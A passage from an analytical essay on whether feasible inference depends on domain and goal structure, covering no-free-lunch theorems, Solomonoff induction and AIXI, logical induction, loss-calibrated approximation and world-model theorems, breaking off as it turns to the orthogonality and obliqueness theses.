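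Giving all 256 functions the same probability is itself an assumption, even though people average over every possibility because, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, they don't want to assume anything about the true one. Equal probabilities amount to tossing a fair coin for each label, so the six known labels carry no information about the other two. With this prior, an exact Bayesian would still give any new combination a 50 per cent chance of being poisonous, however many others they had already seen.

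*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) criticises the uniform average but also gives a version of the result that only counts cases. In this version, any given level of error occurs in the same number of possible situations for every method. Each rule in the table is completely right under one function, half right under two and completely wrong under one. How well a rule performs depends on which of these functions actually occur.

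The uniform average also gives nearly all its weight to functions with no pattern. Of all possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, fewer than one in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real data are far more structured than this, so the theorem is no reason to design a special learner for each problem. Their argument is consistent with Wolpert's own mathematics, in which a method's accuracy depends on how well it is aligned with the functions that occur in the real world.

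A second theorem, which doesn't use an average, shows that every learner does badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. This rules out a method that is best on every problem, but not one that does well on most of the problems an agent will meet.

### A prior over all programs

To beat 50 per cent, a learner has to treat some patterns as more probable than others. Solomonoff proposed favouring those that a short computer program can produce. Take a *universal machine* $U$, which can run any program, and give it a program whose bits come from coin tosses. The probability that the output begins with a string $x$ is

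$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. To predict the next symbol $a$, the reasoner computes $M(xa)/M(x)$, which is Bayes' rule applied to programs.

If some computable process $\mu$ generates the data, Solomonoff's predictor has a limited total error, as Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, explain:

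$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$, and $K(\mu)$, the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program for the process. If that program has 1,000 bits, the limit is 693. A prediction that gets the probabilities of both 0 and 1 wrong by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the total, so on average the predictor can make at most about 35,000 errors of that size, even over an infinite sequence.

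This formula applies equally to weather records, novels and chess games. But nobody can compute $M$, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them.

### Which machine?

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of programming language because program length does. The effect of this choice is usually considered limited, since any universal machine can simulate any other with the help of a translation program. Changing machines therefore changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant number of bits.

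That constant can be enormous. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers a machine on which every program is longer than $m$ bits. The limit on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor is then above $m$, so it guarantees nothing about the first $m$ predictions. A predictor would eventually recover from a bad start, but an agent that also chooses actions may not. Hutter's theoretical agent *AIXI* uses a universal prior to predict the results of its actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky or malicious choice of machine can make AIXI behave absurdly.

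Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the prior gives 98 per cent probability to a world that is normal except that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows the routine, this world produces the same observations as the normal one, so the agent's belief in it never changes. Departing from the routine has an expected reward of at most about 0.02, so the agent will follow the routine as long as it expects the routine to earn more than that. Leike and Hutter call such a prior *dogmatic*, and can construct one for any computable routine, including doing nothing.

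Requiring that a short program can translate between a machine and some ordinary one would not exclude the dogmatic machine in this example. The dogmatic machine needs at most 6 extra bits to run the ordinary one. Translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of the routine, which is very short for "do nothing". Markus Müller looked for a natural choice of machine by studying how easily machines imitate each other, but found that his method doesn't single one out.

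Adding extra exploration to AIXI helps, because an agent that sometimes departs from the routine will discover that nothing terrible happens. One such agent provably approaches the best possible performance on average over time, whichever machine it starts with. But Leike and Hutter point out that the agent must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The agent can also satisfy the theorem by falling into a trap where no action earns much reward, because poor performance is then the best available.

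### The cost of a computable version

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. His method, *Levin search*, runs all programs side by side and gives each program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the total time. If an $\ell$-bit program finds the answer in $t$ steps, the search finds it in about $2^\ell \times t$ steps. The factor $2^\ell$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in this sense Levin search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor.

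For a 50-bit program, which is only as long as six characters of ordinary text, the constant is about $10^{15}$. If the program takes a millisecond to run, the search takes about 36,000 years. But if prior knowledge of the domain is built into the programming language as useful operations, and this shrinks the program to 30 bits, the search takes 12 days.

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, needs a similar amount of computation. It considers only policies of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision, and needs on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps for each decision. It also shares AIXI's problem of choosing a machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a universal prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any actions.

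Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* gives less weight to programs that are long or slow. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight about as much as adding one bit to its length. This makes the prior computable, but not easy to compute. A fast program produces the blinking light, so the speed prior would soon predict it. No efficient method can do that if secure generators exist.

A narrower prior can require much less computation. *Context tree weighting* quickly computes an exact Bayesian average over a huge number of models in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of recent ones. However, it can't learn patterns outside that class, such as the digits of π.

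### Betting on mathematics

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing power, so it never has to guess the result of a calculation. But a real reasoner may know exactly how to calculate π and still be unsure whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

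Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A *trader* is a program that decides, in polynomial time, what to buy and sell each day at the current prices.

Suppose the reasoner always prices shares in "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, and each share pays $1 if the statement is true. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that keeps selling these shares gains 20 cents per share on average, and its profits grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices never let an efficient trader with a limited tolerance for losses make unlimited profits. Its prices for distant digits must therefore approach 10 cents, unless the digits can be predicted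 efficiently, in which case it must learn to predict them.

According to the main theorem in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), for any process that gradually proves theorems, some computable sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues maintains a growing pool of traders, calculates their combined orders each day, and sets prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. In the limit, these prices, read as probabilities, become logically consistent, and they predict sequences at least as well as Solomonoff's prior.

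The theorem doesn't guarantee good beliefs by any particular date. A trader that profits on only finitely many days makes a finite profit, so a reasoner could misprice its first billion billion statements and still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges. The algorithm shows that a general method for reasoning with limited time can exist, but someone who needs an answer by a deadline has to use a different method.

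### Do real problems have simple answers?

A preference for simplicity is useful only if real data often has simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels of many real datasets, then used the networks to compress those labels. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than a plain list of the labels. Labels chosen by coin tosses could almost never be compressed this much. The blinking light also has a short description, but here ordinary training found one, which is a stronger result than showing that one exists.

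In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used *convolutional* networks, which engineers designed for photographs on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They gave the networks tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, with each column turned into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these "images" had no special relationship, but the networks still predicted well. A bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed explained most of this success.

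Language models also tend to give simpler sequences higher probability. One test used sequences generated by short formulas, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, released in 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their formulas became more complex, much as Solomonoff's prior does. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings were much more likely to produce simple, repetitive sequences than complicated ones.

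*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such a preference. Engineers often penalise networks for large weights, and the paper proves that, for increasingly complex tasks, a correctly scaled penalty leads to nearly optimal compression. But the proof applies to the best network overall, which training may not find.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is weak evidence of anything like Solomonoff induction. A predictor can exploit statistical regularities without weighing all possible programs by their length. This is a fair objection to calling language models universal reasoners, but it matters less for the narrower claim that a broad preference for simplicity helps in many domains, since that claim doesn't depend on where the preference comes from.

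Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a program could choose the right learner for each problem automatically. If it picks one of $N$ candidates by testing them on $n$ examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ its error on new cases exceeds its error in the test by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100 million candidates, 20,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, this comes to 2.4 percentage points (Goldblum and colleagues give a looser figure of 3.4). The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the program still has to train all 100 million of them, which is why Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical. As with Levin search, the main limitation is computing time.

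### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a simple universal language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Each network processed 64 million sequences over 500,000 training rounds. This is the same idea as a prior-data fitted network, but the prior covers programs instead of tables.

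Larger networks predicted better, and training transformers on random programs slightly improved their performance on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate test on the kind of data that context tree weighting handles exactly, the largest transformer matched the exact Bayesian answer. But the transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff induction.

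They also observe that random programs could in principle produce a chess program or the works of Shakespeare but almost never will. Text written by people has the advantage of already resembling the tasks people care about. Changing how they sampled programs made interesting ones 137 times more common, and they prove that such changes can preserve universality, but someone still has to decide which programs count as interesting.

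Later work is divided on how general such networks are. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that predicting the next symbol of large and varied datasets implicitly carries out algorithmic compression and amortised Bayesian inference. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, tested a more modest kind of generality by training fairly small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, or combinations of these. They found that a single network could do well on several types of data but, unlike much larger models, generally transferred poorly to types it had not trained on.

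A theorem in Li and Teng's *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) may help explain such gaps. Suppose a network's expected penalty in training exceeds a universal predictor's by only $\eta = 0.001$ bits. Averaged over the prior, its total squared error is then at most 0.0007 higher. But in an environment with prior probability $w$, the extra error can be on the order of $\eta/w$. If $w$ is one in a million, the universal predictor's total error is at most 14, while the network's could be in the hundreds.

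This can happen when a network starts guessing at random after an opening that rarely occurs in training. The mistake barely raises the training penalty, but in an environment that always begins with that opening, the network keeps guessing at random. The small network that served two clinics had the same weakness.

Approximation also makes the choice of machine more important. If translating between two machines takes 20 bits, an exact Solomonoff predictor loses little by using the wrong one. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound multiplies $\eta$ by up to $4^{20}$, about a trillion. They suggest adding training data from any family of problems that matters. If a family makes up a tenth of the data, the part of the bound due to approximation falls to roughly ten times $\eta$, however rare the family was before. The designer can therefore make the network reliable in a domain,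 provided she knows in advance that the domain matters.

### Can a learner acquire the structure it needs?

Premise 3 is that feasible methods rely on domain-specific structure. The strongest reply is that one general learner could acquire this structure from data. Skilled reasoners do have a great deal of it, and knowledge of chess openings is useless for diagnosing a cough, but the same learner could learn both chess and medicine. Intelligence would then produce domain-specific structure without needing it first.

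AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a good example of a general method replacing domain-specific ones. One algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules, and became stronger than the best existing programs at all three. It also rediscovered many human chess openings. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) supports the same point with a theoretical result. Its ideal learner starts with a prior over universal machines and updates it on a whole dataset, so experience gradually corrects a poor choice of machine. The learner's total extra error has a fixed limit. If the process that generates the data takes 10,000 bits to describe, then after a million examples the average extra error is at most 0.01 bits per example.

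Such learning can take a lot of data. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in training, roughly 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 60 years. It could do this because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and quickly. A doctor can't treat 44 million patients to find out which drugs work. AlphaZero's design also assumed a game with two players and no hidden information, which is true of chess and Go but not poker.

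How much data a learner needs depends heavily on what she assumes at the start. Suppose the forager records 30 features, which have over a billion combinations. Without assumptions, she would have to learn the label of every combination separately. If she assumes that the label depends on at most three features, only about a million functions are possible. After about 370 random examples, she can be 99 per cent sure that any function that fits them all is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. A computer can check all million functions in seconds. Her assumption is a case of sparse dependence, so it isn't specific to mushrooms.

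Sometimes there is enough data to identify the answer but not enough time to compute it. Suppose a disease occurs when an odd number of certain genes are active, nobody knows which of 1,000 genes matter, and one diagnosis in ten is wrong. A few thousand patients would provide enough information to identify the right set of genes. But there are $2^{1000}$ possible sets, and every known method for finding the right one would take far too long. If a biologist already knows that exactly two genes matter, only 499,500 sets remain, and a laptop can test them all almost immediately.

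The reply therefore succeeds against a strong version of premise 3, in which an agent must start with separate assumptions for each subject. Assuming simplicity and sparse dependence is enough to begin learning in many subjects, and the learner can acquire much of the rest. But these are still assumptions about the world, and a learner can't get all of them from data, because without any assumptions it couldn't use the data to infer anything about new cases. The reply also works only if the learner has enough time and examples before it has to act.

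Animals often don't rely on a general learning method alone. A newborn foal has to stand and follow its mother within hours, so it can't learn everything about balance by trial and error. Much of the structure it needs is innate, but that structure evolved through mutation and selection, a general method that works the same way for hooves, eyes and immune systems. This took hundreds of millions of years, and most of the unsuccessful variants died out.

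## Does the best approximation depend on what the agent wants?

A foal's innate sense of balance helps it whether it is running towards its mother or away from a wolf. Like that sense of balance, most of the structure described so far suits some environments better than others but serves many goals within those environments. Premise 4 is the further claim that feasible methods also exploit goal-specific structure.

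Any approximation to the posterior is wrong somewhere, and the same error can matter a lot to one agent and not at all to another.

### The price of acting on the wrong posterior

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues judge an approximation by the decision it leads to. Let $R_p(a)$ be the expected loss of action $a$ under the exact posterior $p$. Let $a_p$ be the action with the lowest expected loss under $p$, and $a_q$ the action with the lowest expected loss under the approximation $q$. Their divergence between the two distributions is

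$$d_L(p \,\|\, q) = R_p(a_q) - R_p(a_p)$$

which is the extra loss an agent should expect from acting on $q$ instead of $p$. *Loss-calibrated inference* means choosing the approximation that makes this extra loss as small as possible.

In the nuclear power plant example, suppose that shutting the plant down costs 10 units. The exact posterior gives a 5 per cent chance that the plant is above its critical temperature, while a bell curve fitted to the main peak gives only 0.1 per cent. How much harm this error does depends on the cost of a meltdown.

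| Cost of a meltdown | Expected loss of running (exact) | Expected loss of running (bell curve) | Best action (exact) | Best action (bell curve) | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | Run | Run | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | Shut down | Run | 40 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | Shut down | Shut down | 0 |

The bell curve is equally inaccurate in all three rows, but it leads to a bad decision only if the operator assigns a meltdown a loss of between 200 and 10,000 units. The best approximation can therefore depend on the utility function, even though the exact posterior does not.

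Fitting the whole posterior more evenly, the usual remedy, doesn't always help. In the paper's version of the example, a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the posterior still put too little probability above the critical temperature, so the operator still left the plant running.

However, $d_L$ is a weak test of an approximation. With only two actions available, infinitely many bell curves lead to the right action, and $d_L$ is zero for all of them. In the middle row, one of these curves puts the probability of a meltdown close to 100 per cent, though the real chance is 5 per cent.

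The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a special case of $d_L$. If the agent's action is to report a whole probability distribution, and its loss is the logarithmic penalty used to train amortised networks, then the extra loss from using $q$ is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. So even this standard measure of accuracy is tied to the task of reporting good probabilities, though those probabilities are useful for many other tasks.

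### Does calibration pay?

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their idea on *Gaussian processes*, which are priors over smooth curves. In the simplest case, predicting a quantity from $N$ data points, the exact posterior has a formula, but computing it takes time proportional to $N^3$. A faster approximation builds the curve from only $k$ of the points.

The version of this approximation with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence usually doesn't have the lowest squared prediction error. The prediction error depends on which cases the user needs to predict, but the divergence doesn't. For example, someone who only needs forecasts for the winter should accept large errors in July.

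But the calibrated version was also much slower to compute. Minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the goal-neutral method, takes about $Nk^2$ steps, because some of the slowest terms to compute cancel. Minimising the prediction error takes about $N^3$. With 10,000 points and $k = 100$, that is a trillion steps instead of a hundred million. The goal-specific approximation was better for its purpose, but it took about as many steps as computing the exact answer. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues left open the problem of finding a fast method with a lower prediction error.

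They also tested yes-or-no predictions, for which the posterior has no simple formula. They generated 100 small datasets and varied the loss for a false alarm, while keeping the loss for a missed case at 1. Their algorithm starts from the *Laplace approximation*, a bell curve centred on the posterior's highest point, and adjusts it to the loss. They compared it with the plain Laplace approximation and *expectation propagation*, a method that does not use the loss and is designed to keep $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ low. In the table, 0 means decisions as good as the exact posterior's, and 1 means always making the opposite decision.

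| Cost of a false alarm | Laplace | Loss-calibrated | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.19 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

These figures are for test cases from the same range as the training data. Calibration helped a little when the loss for a false alarm was 0.19, and hardly at all when it was 0.05, where there was the most room for improvement. Expectation propagation beat the calibrated method in all 15 combinations of losses and test ranges. This was a proof of concept, and a calibrated form of expectation propagation might do better. But in these experiments, replacing a poor approximation with a good one helped far more than adjusting the poor one to the goal.

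### Which errors can a decision tolerate?

Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, works out which features of a posterior a given decision depends on. An approximation is *adequate* for a decision, at tolerance $\varepsilon$, if acting on it instead of the exact posterior raises expected loss by at most $\varepsilon$. If the goal is to minimise squared error, any approximation with the right mean is adequate even at $\varepsilon = 0$, whatever its shape. For a yes-or-no prediction where both kinds of error are equally bad, the approximate probability only has to be on the same side of 50 per cent as the exact one. A baker deciding how many loaves to bake needs only the 75th percentile of demand if she loses three times as much money on each loaf she is short as on each loaf left over.

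Plummer also measures how far an inadequate approximation is from an adequate one. At the power plant with a meltdown cost of 1,000, the operator should shut down if the chance of overheating is above 1 per cent. Raising the approximate probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent is a change of about 0.014 in Kullback-Leibler divergence, while raising it to the true 5 per cent is a change of about 0.148. The operator therefore needs only about a tenth of the full correction to make the right decision.

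One of Plummer's examples shows that an approximation with a better overall fit can be worse for a particular decision. The example's numbers could describe the measurements of a surveyor who measures four hills, two from each of two base camps. The errors have a correlation of 0.70 in the first pair and 0.35 in the second, and each height has a variance of 1. Her software can store only one of the two correlations. She wants to know how uncertain each pair's combined height is, and her loss is the squared error of her answer.

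| Correlation stored | Divergence from the posterior | Extra loss for the first pair | Extra loss for the second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.074 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Second pair | 0.624 | 0.49 | 0 |

By the usual standard, the first approximation is much better. But if she cares only about the second pair, she should use the other. (Plummer used ChatGPT to help develop the paper's mathematics, but a reader can check this example by hand.)

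If the software could store one more number, she could keep both correlations and there would be no conflict. Plummer generalizes this by counting how many independent features of a posterior a decision requires, which depends on the tolerance. In an example with two variances and a correlation that matters less, a strict tolerance requires all three, a looser one only the variances, and a very loose one nothing beyond the starting approximation. This theory covers only small changes around an approximation, and it assumes that the user already knows how harmful each kind of error is. In practice she would have to estimate that too.

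### Training a network to act

An agent could also choose actions without computing a posterior. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, train one network to choose which measurements to take and a second to turn the results into an action. They run both networks in simulated worlds and adjust them to reduce the loss. This is a form of amortised inference in which neither network has to represent a posterior.

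Most earlier methods in this field choose measurements by how much information they are expected to give, regardless of what the information is for. Rossa and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every loss has a matching measure of uncertainty, so that minimising the expected loss is equivalent to minimising that measure. Variance matches squared error. The usual measure of information matches the logarithmic loss, so choosing measurements by expected information amounts to choosing that loss.

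In one experiment, the first network applied small twists to a swinging pendulum over 50 steps, and the second estimated three of the pendulum's physical properties. Rossa and colleagues trained one version on ordinary squared error and another on an error that gave some properties more weight than others. They compared both with *DAD*, an older method whose measuring network is trained only to gain information. They gave DAD a separate final network for each kind of error.

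| Method | Squared error (thousandths) | Weighted error (thousandths) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-BED, trained on squared error | 6.0 | 4.9 | 240 |
| Action-BED, trained on weighted error | 9.8 | 3.5 | 290 |
| DAD, with a final network for each error | 7.2 | 4.4 | About 670 for either |

Each specialist was best at its own task and took less than half as long to train as DAD. But DAD beat each specialist at the other's task. As premise 4 would lead us to expect, a method that suits one goal serves another worse when training is limited.

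The specialised methods also did better on a harder task with two linked pendulums. Their squared error was about half of DAD's, after 501 minutes of training instead of 934. ALINE, a method that does learn to approximate the posterior, took about 3,000 minutes and had ten times the error. On a task with handwritten digits, where the system could look at only five small patches of each image, Action-BED recognised 97.4 per cent of new digits after 9 minutes of training. The best competing method reached 95.1 per cent after 12 minutes.

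ALINE did outperform Action-BED in one comparison, where the task was to find two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements. Its squared error was less than half of Action-BED's, but it took about 2.5 times as long to train (2,962 minutes instead of 1,171). So a method that approximates the posterior can produce better actions than one trained directly to act, at least when the user has time for the longer training.

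On the same task, Rossa and colleagues trained another version of Action-BED with a loss that keeps rewarding greater precision even when the error is already tiny. Surprisingly, its measurements were more informative, by the standard measure, than those of the methods trained to seek information. A demanding enough goal can therefore lead an agent to collect evidence that would be useful for many other goals. This version's final estimates were still specialised, however. They were usually very precise but occasionally far off, so their average squared error was five times that of the version trained on squared error.

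### What to imagine, and what to leave out of a model

People may also adapt their approximations to their goals. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed in 2018 that people decide by imagining a few possible outcomes, and that extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants. In their model, *utility-weighted sampling*, a person imagines outcome $o$ with probability

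$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\lvert u(o) - \bar{u}\rvert$$

where $p(o)$ is the outcome's real probability, $u(o)$ is its utility, and $\bar{u}$ is a typical utility, which she could take from similar decisions in the past. She then gives less weight to the outcomes she has over-sampled.

Suppose a homeowner has a 1 per cent chance of a fire that would cost her 1,000 units, so that her average loss is 10. If she imagined five outcomes in proportion to their probability, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none of them was a fire, and she would then see no reason to buy insurance. Under the formula, the fire has a weight of 0.01 × 990 and no fire has a weight of 0.99 × 10. These are equal, so each outcome she imagines has a 50 per cent chance of being a fire, and the chance that none of the five is a fire falls to 3 per cent. A lodger with nothing to lose in a fire has no reason to imagine one,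 even if he agrees with the homeowner about how likely it is.

Correcting the weights is imperfect with so few samples. Lieder and his colleagues argued that this explains why people overestimate how often extreme events happen, along with several other biases in memory and choice. They see these errors as a side effect of using limited thinking time well.

Planning offers a similar saving. A planner with a model of its environment needs the model to predict how good the results of its actions will be, and other mistakes are harmless. Christopher Grimm and colleagues called this *value equivalence* in 2020. Roughly, two models are equivalent for a set of goals if they predict the same immediate rewards, and if

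$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,v(s') = \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)\,v(s')$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every relevant way $v$ of assigning values to the next state $s'$.

For example, suppose a corridor takes a delivery robot to the red room 80 per cent of the time and to the blue room 20 per cent of the time. A model with these two figures swapped leads to the same plans if both rooms are equally good for the robot, but it leads to mistakes once the robot has a delivery for the red room.

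Each new goal can reveal errors in the model that didn't affect the earlier goals. In a building with 20 rooms, the model needs 19 independent probabilities to describe where each action in each room leads, so 19 sufficiently different ways of valuing the rooms determine them all. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that as the set of goals and plans grows, the set of equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left.

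### What an agent must know to be good at many things

That result concerns agents that plan with an explicit model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar about any agent that is competent at enough goals, regardless of how it works internally.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and every state is reachable from every other. A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also combine several simple goals to be achieved in order, and its *depth* is the number of them. It can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault".

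Nobody is perfect at such tasks, so Richens and colleagues require only *bounded* competence. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

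The method gives the agent choices that reveal what it expects. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and must first press a red or a blue button. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot presses blue when $k$ is small and red when $k$ is large. If it switches at around $k = 70$, its behaviour contains the information that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, even if nothing inside the robot looks like a model of a door.

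For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points at a depth of 101, and 0.75 points at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does reasonably well on long enough goals compared with the best possible agent. The proof only requires competence at a small set of choices like the one between the buttons, not at every goal up to that depth.

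Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, we can't use its behaviour to put a useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. The operator who only has to choose between running the plant and shutting it down is in a similar position.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't cover environments the agent can only partly observe, where most of the difficulties of Bayesian inference arise. It also shows only that an agent's behaviour encodes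 a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

### A model in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can be uniformly competent at every depth, at least if it chooses its actions from its current state and goal alone. Small weaknesses compound over repeated steps. If an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to get through a certain step, and a goal requires that step 500 times, its chance of success is less than 1 per cent of the best agent's.

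Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent is competent at these goals, with $\delta$ below 0.5, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))$$

whatever the agent does elsewhere. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 100 and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 0.8 percentage points, while the earlier formula gives 7.1. The new bound is much better for skilled agents and moderate depths, but unlike the old one it doesn't shrink to zero as the depth grows, unless $\delta$ does too.

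To certify a transition, the examiner must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the procedure is useful for auditing an agent but not for learning about the world from it. Lu and colleagues also prove that some check of this kind is necessary, because if an agent is bad at a set of goals, one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

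They demonstrated the procedure in a maze with 625 positions. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to find a pen and paper at uncertified ones. Its model had these gaps because the agent had limited experience from wandering at random, not because of its goals. An agent that practised only its favourite tasks, however, would probably also end up with gaps in its model, and its goals would then determine where they were.

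### One goal or many

The evidence for and against premise 4 comes from agents in different situations. The operator with one decision, the surveyor with room for one correlation and the homeowner with five samples each have a single task and very little capacity, and the best approximation for each depends on what they want. Premise 4 is true of inference under these conditions, and the pendulum experiment shows that the effect can be large in trained networks.

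This becomes less true as the number of goals grows. Training Action-BED separately for the three losses in that experiment took 817 minutes in total. DAD's measuring network needs training only once, after which each loss requires only a new final network. If each final network takes about 19 minutes to train, as it did for a system that measured at random, DAD could serve all three losses after about 710 minutes. The separately trained Action-BED systems would be more accurate, but DAD would already take less time to train, and the time saved would grow with each additional goal.

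A larger budget has a similar effect. If an agent's losses all lie between 0 and $B$, a standard inequality limits the harm that any approximation can do:

$$d_L(p \,\|\, q) \le B\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The right-hand side depends on how much is at stake but not on which outcomes the agent prefers. With a divergence of 0.0008, about what the small transformers achieved on the secret codes, an agent with losses of up to 100 can expect to lose at most 4 units more than it would with the exact posterior. An agent that can compute a good enough approximation can therefore use it for any goal with stakes of that size. This doesn't help with models in which even rough approximation is infeasible.

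An agent with only one final goal isn't necessarily in the operator's position. A researcher who cares only about curing one disease still has to raise money, run a laboratory, design trials and persuade regulators. Each of these involves many smaller goals, and knowledge that serves all of them will serve many other purposes too.

Goals are likely to matter longest for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in 1,000, Richens and colleagues' bound at a depth of 101 and $\delta = 0.1$ allows an error nearly five times as large as the probability. Two agents could both be competent at many tasks and agree about almost all common events, while only the one that fears a meltdown has a good estimate of how likely one is.

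## Does intractability weaken the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence?

If an agent estimates the risk of a meltdown well only because it fears one, its beliefs depend on its goals. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that goals also depend on intelligence, because agents change what they want as they get better at thinking. She calls this the *obliqueness thesis*.

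The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes. Under the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the axes are at right angles, so we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The opposite extreme, which Taylor calls *diagonality* and associates with the philosopher Nick Land, is that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both views. She thinks more intelligent agents tend to have different goals from less intelligent ones, but don't all end up with the same goal. She also thinks minds don't generally divide into beliefs that improve with thinking and values that thinking doesn't change. She roughly guesses that the truth is only 3 degrees from the diagonal, and one of her readers guessed 60, though she admits it is unclear what such a number would measure.

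### The argument from bounded rationality

Her main argument begins like this:

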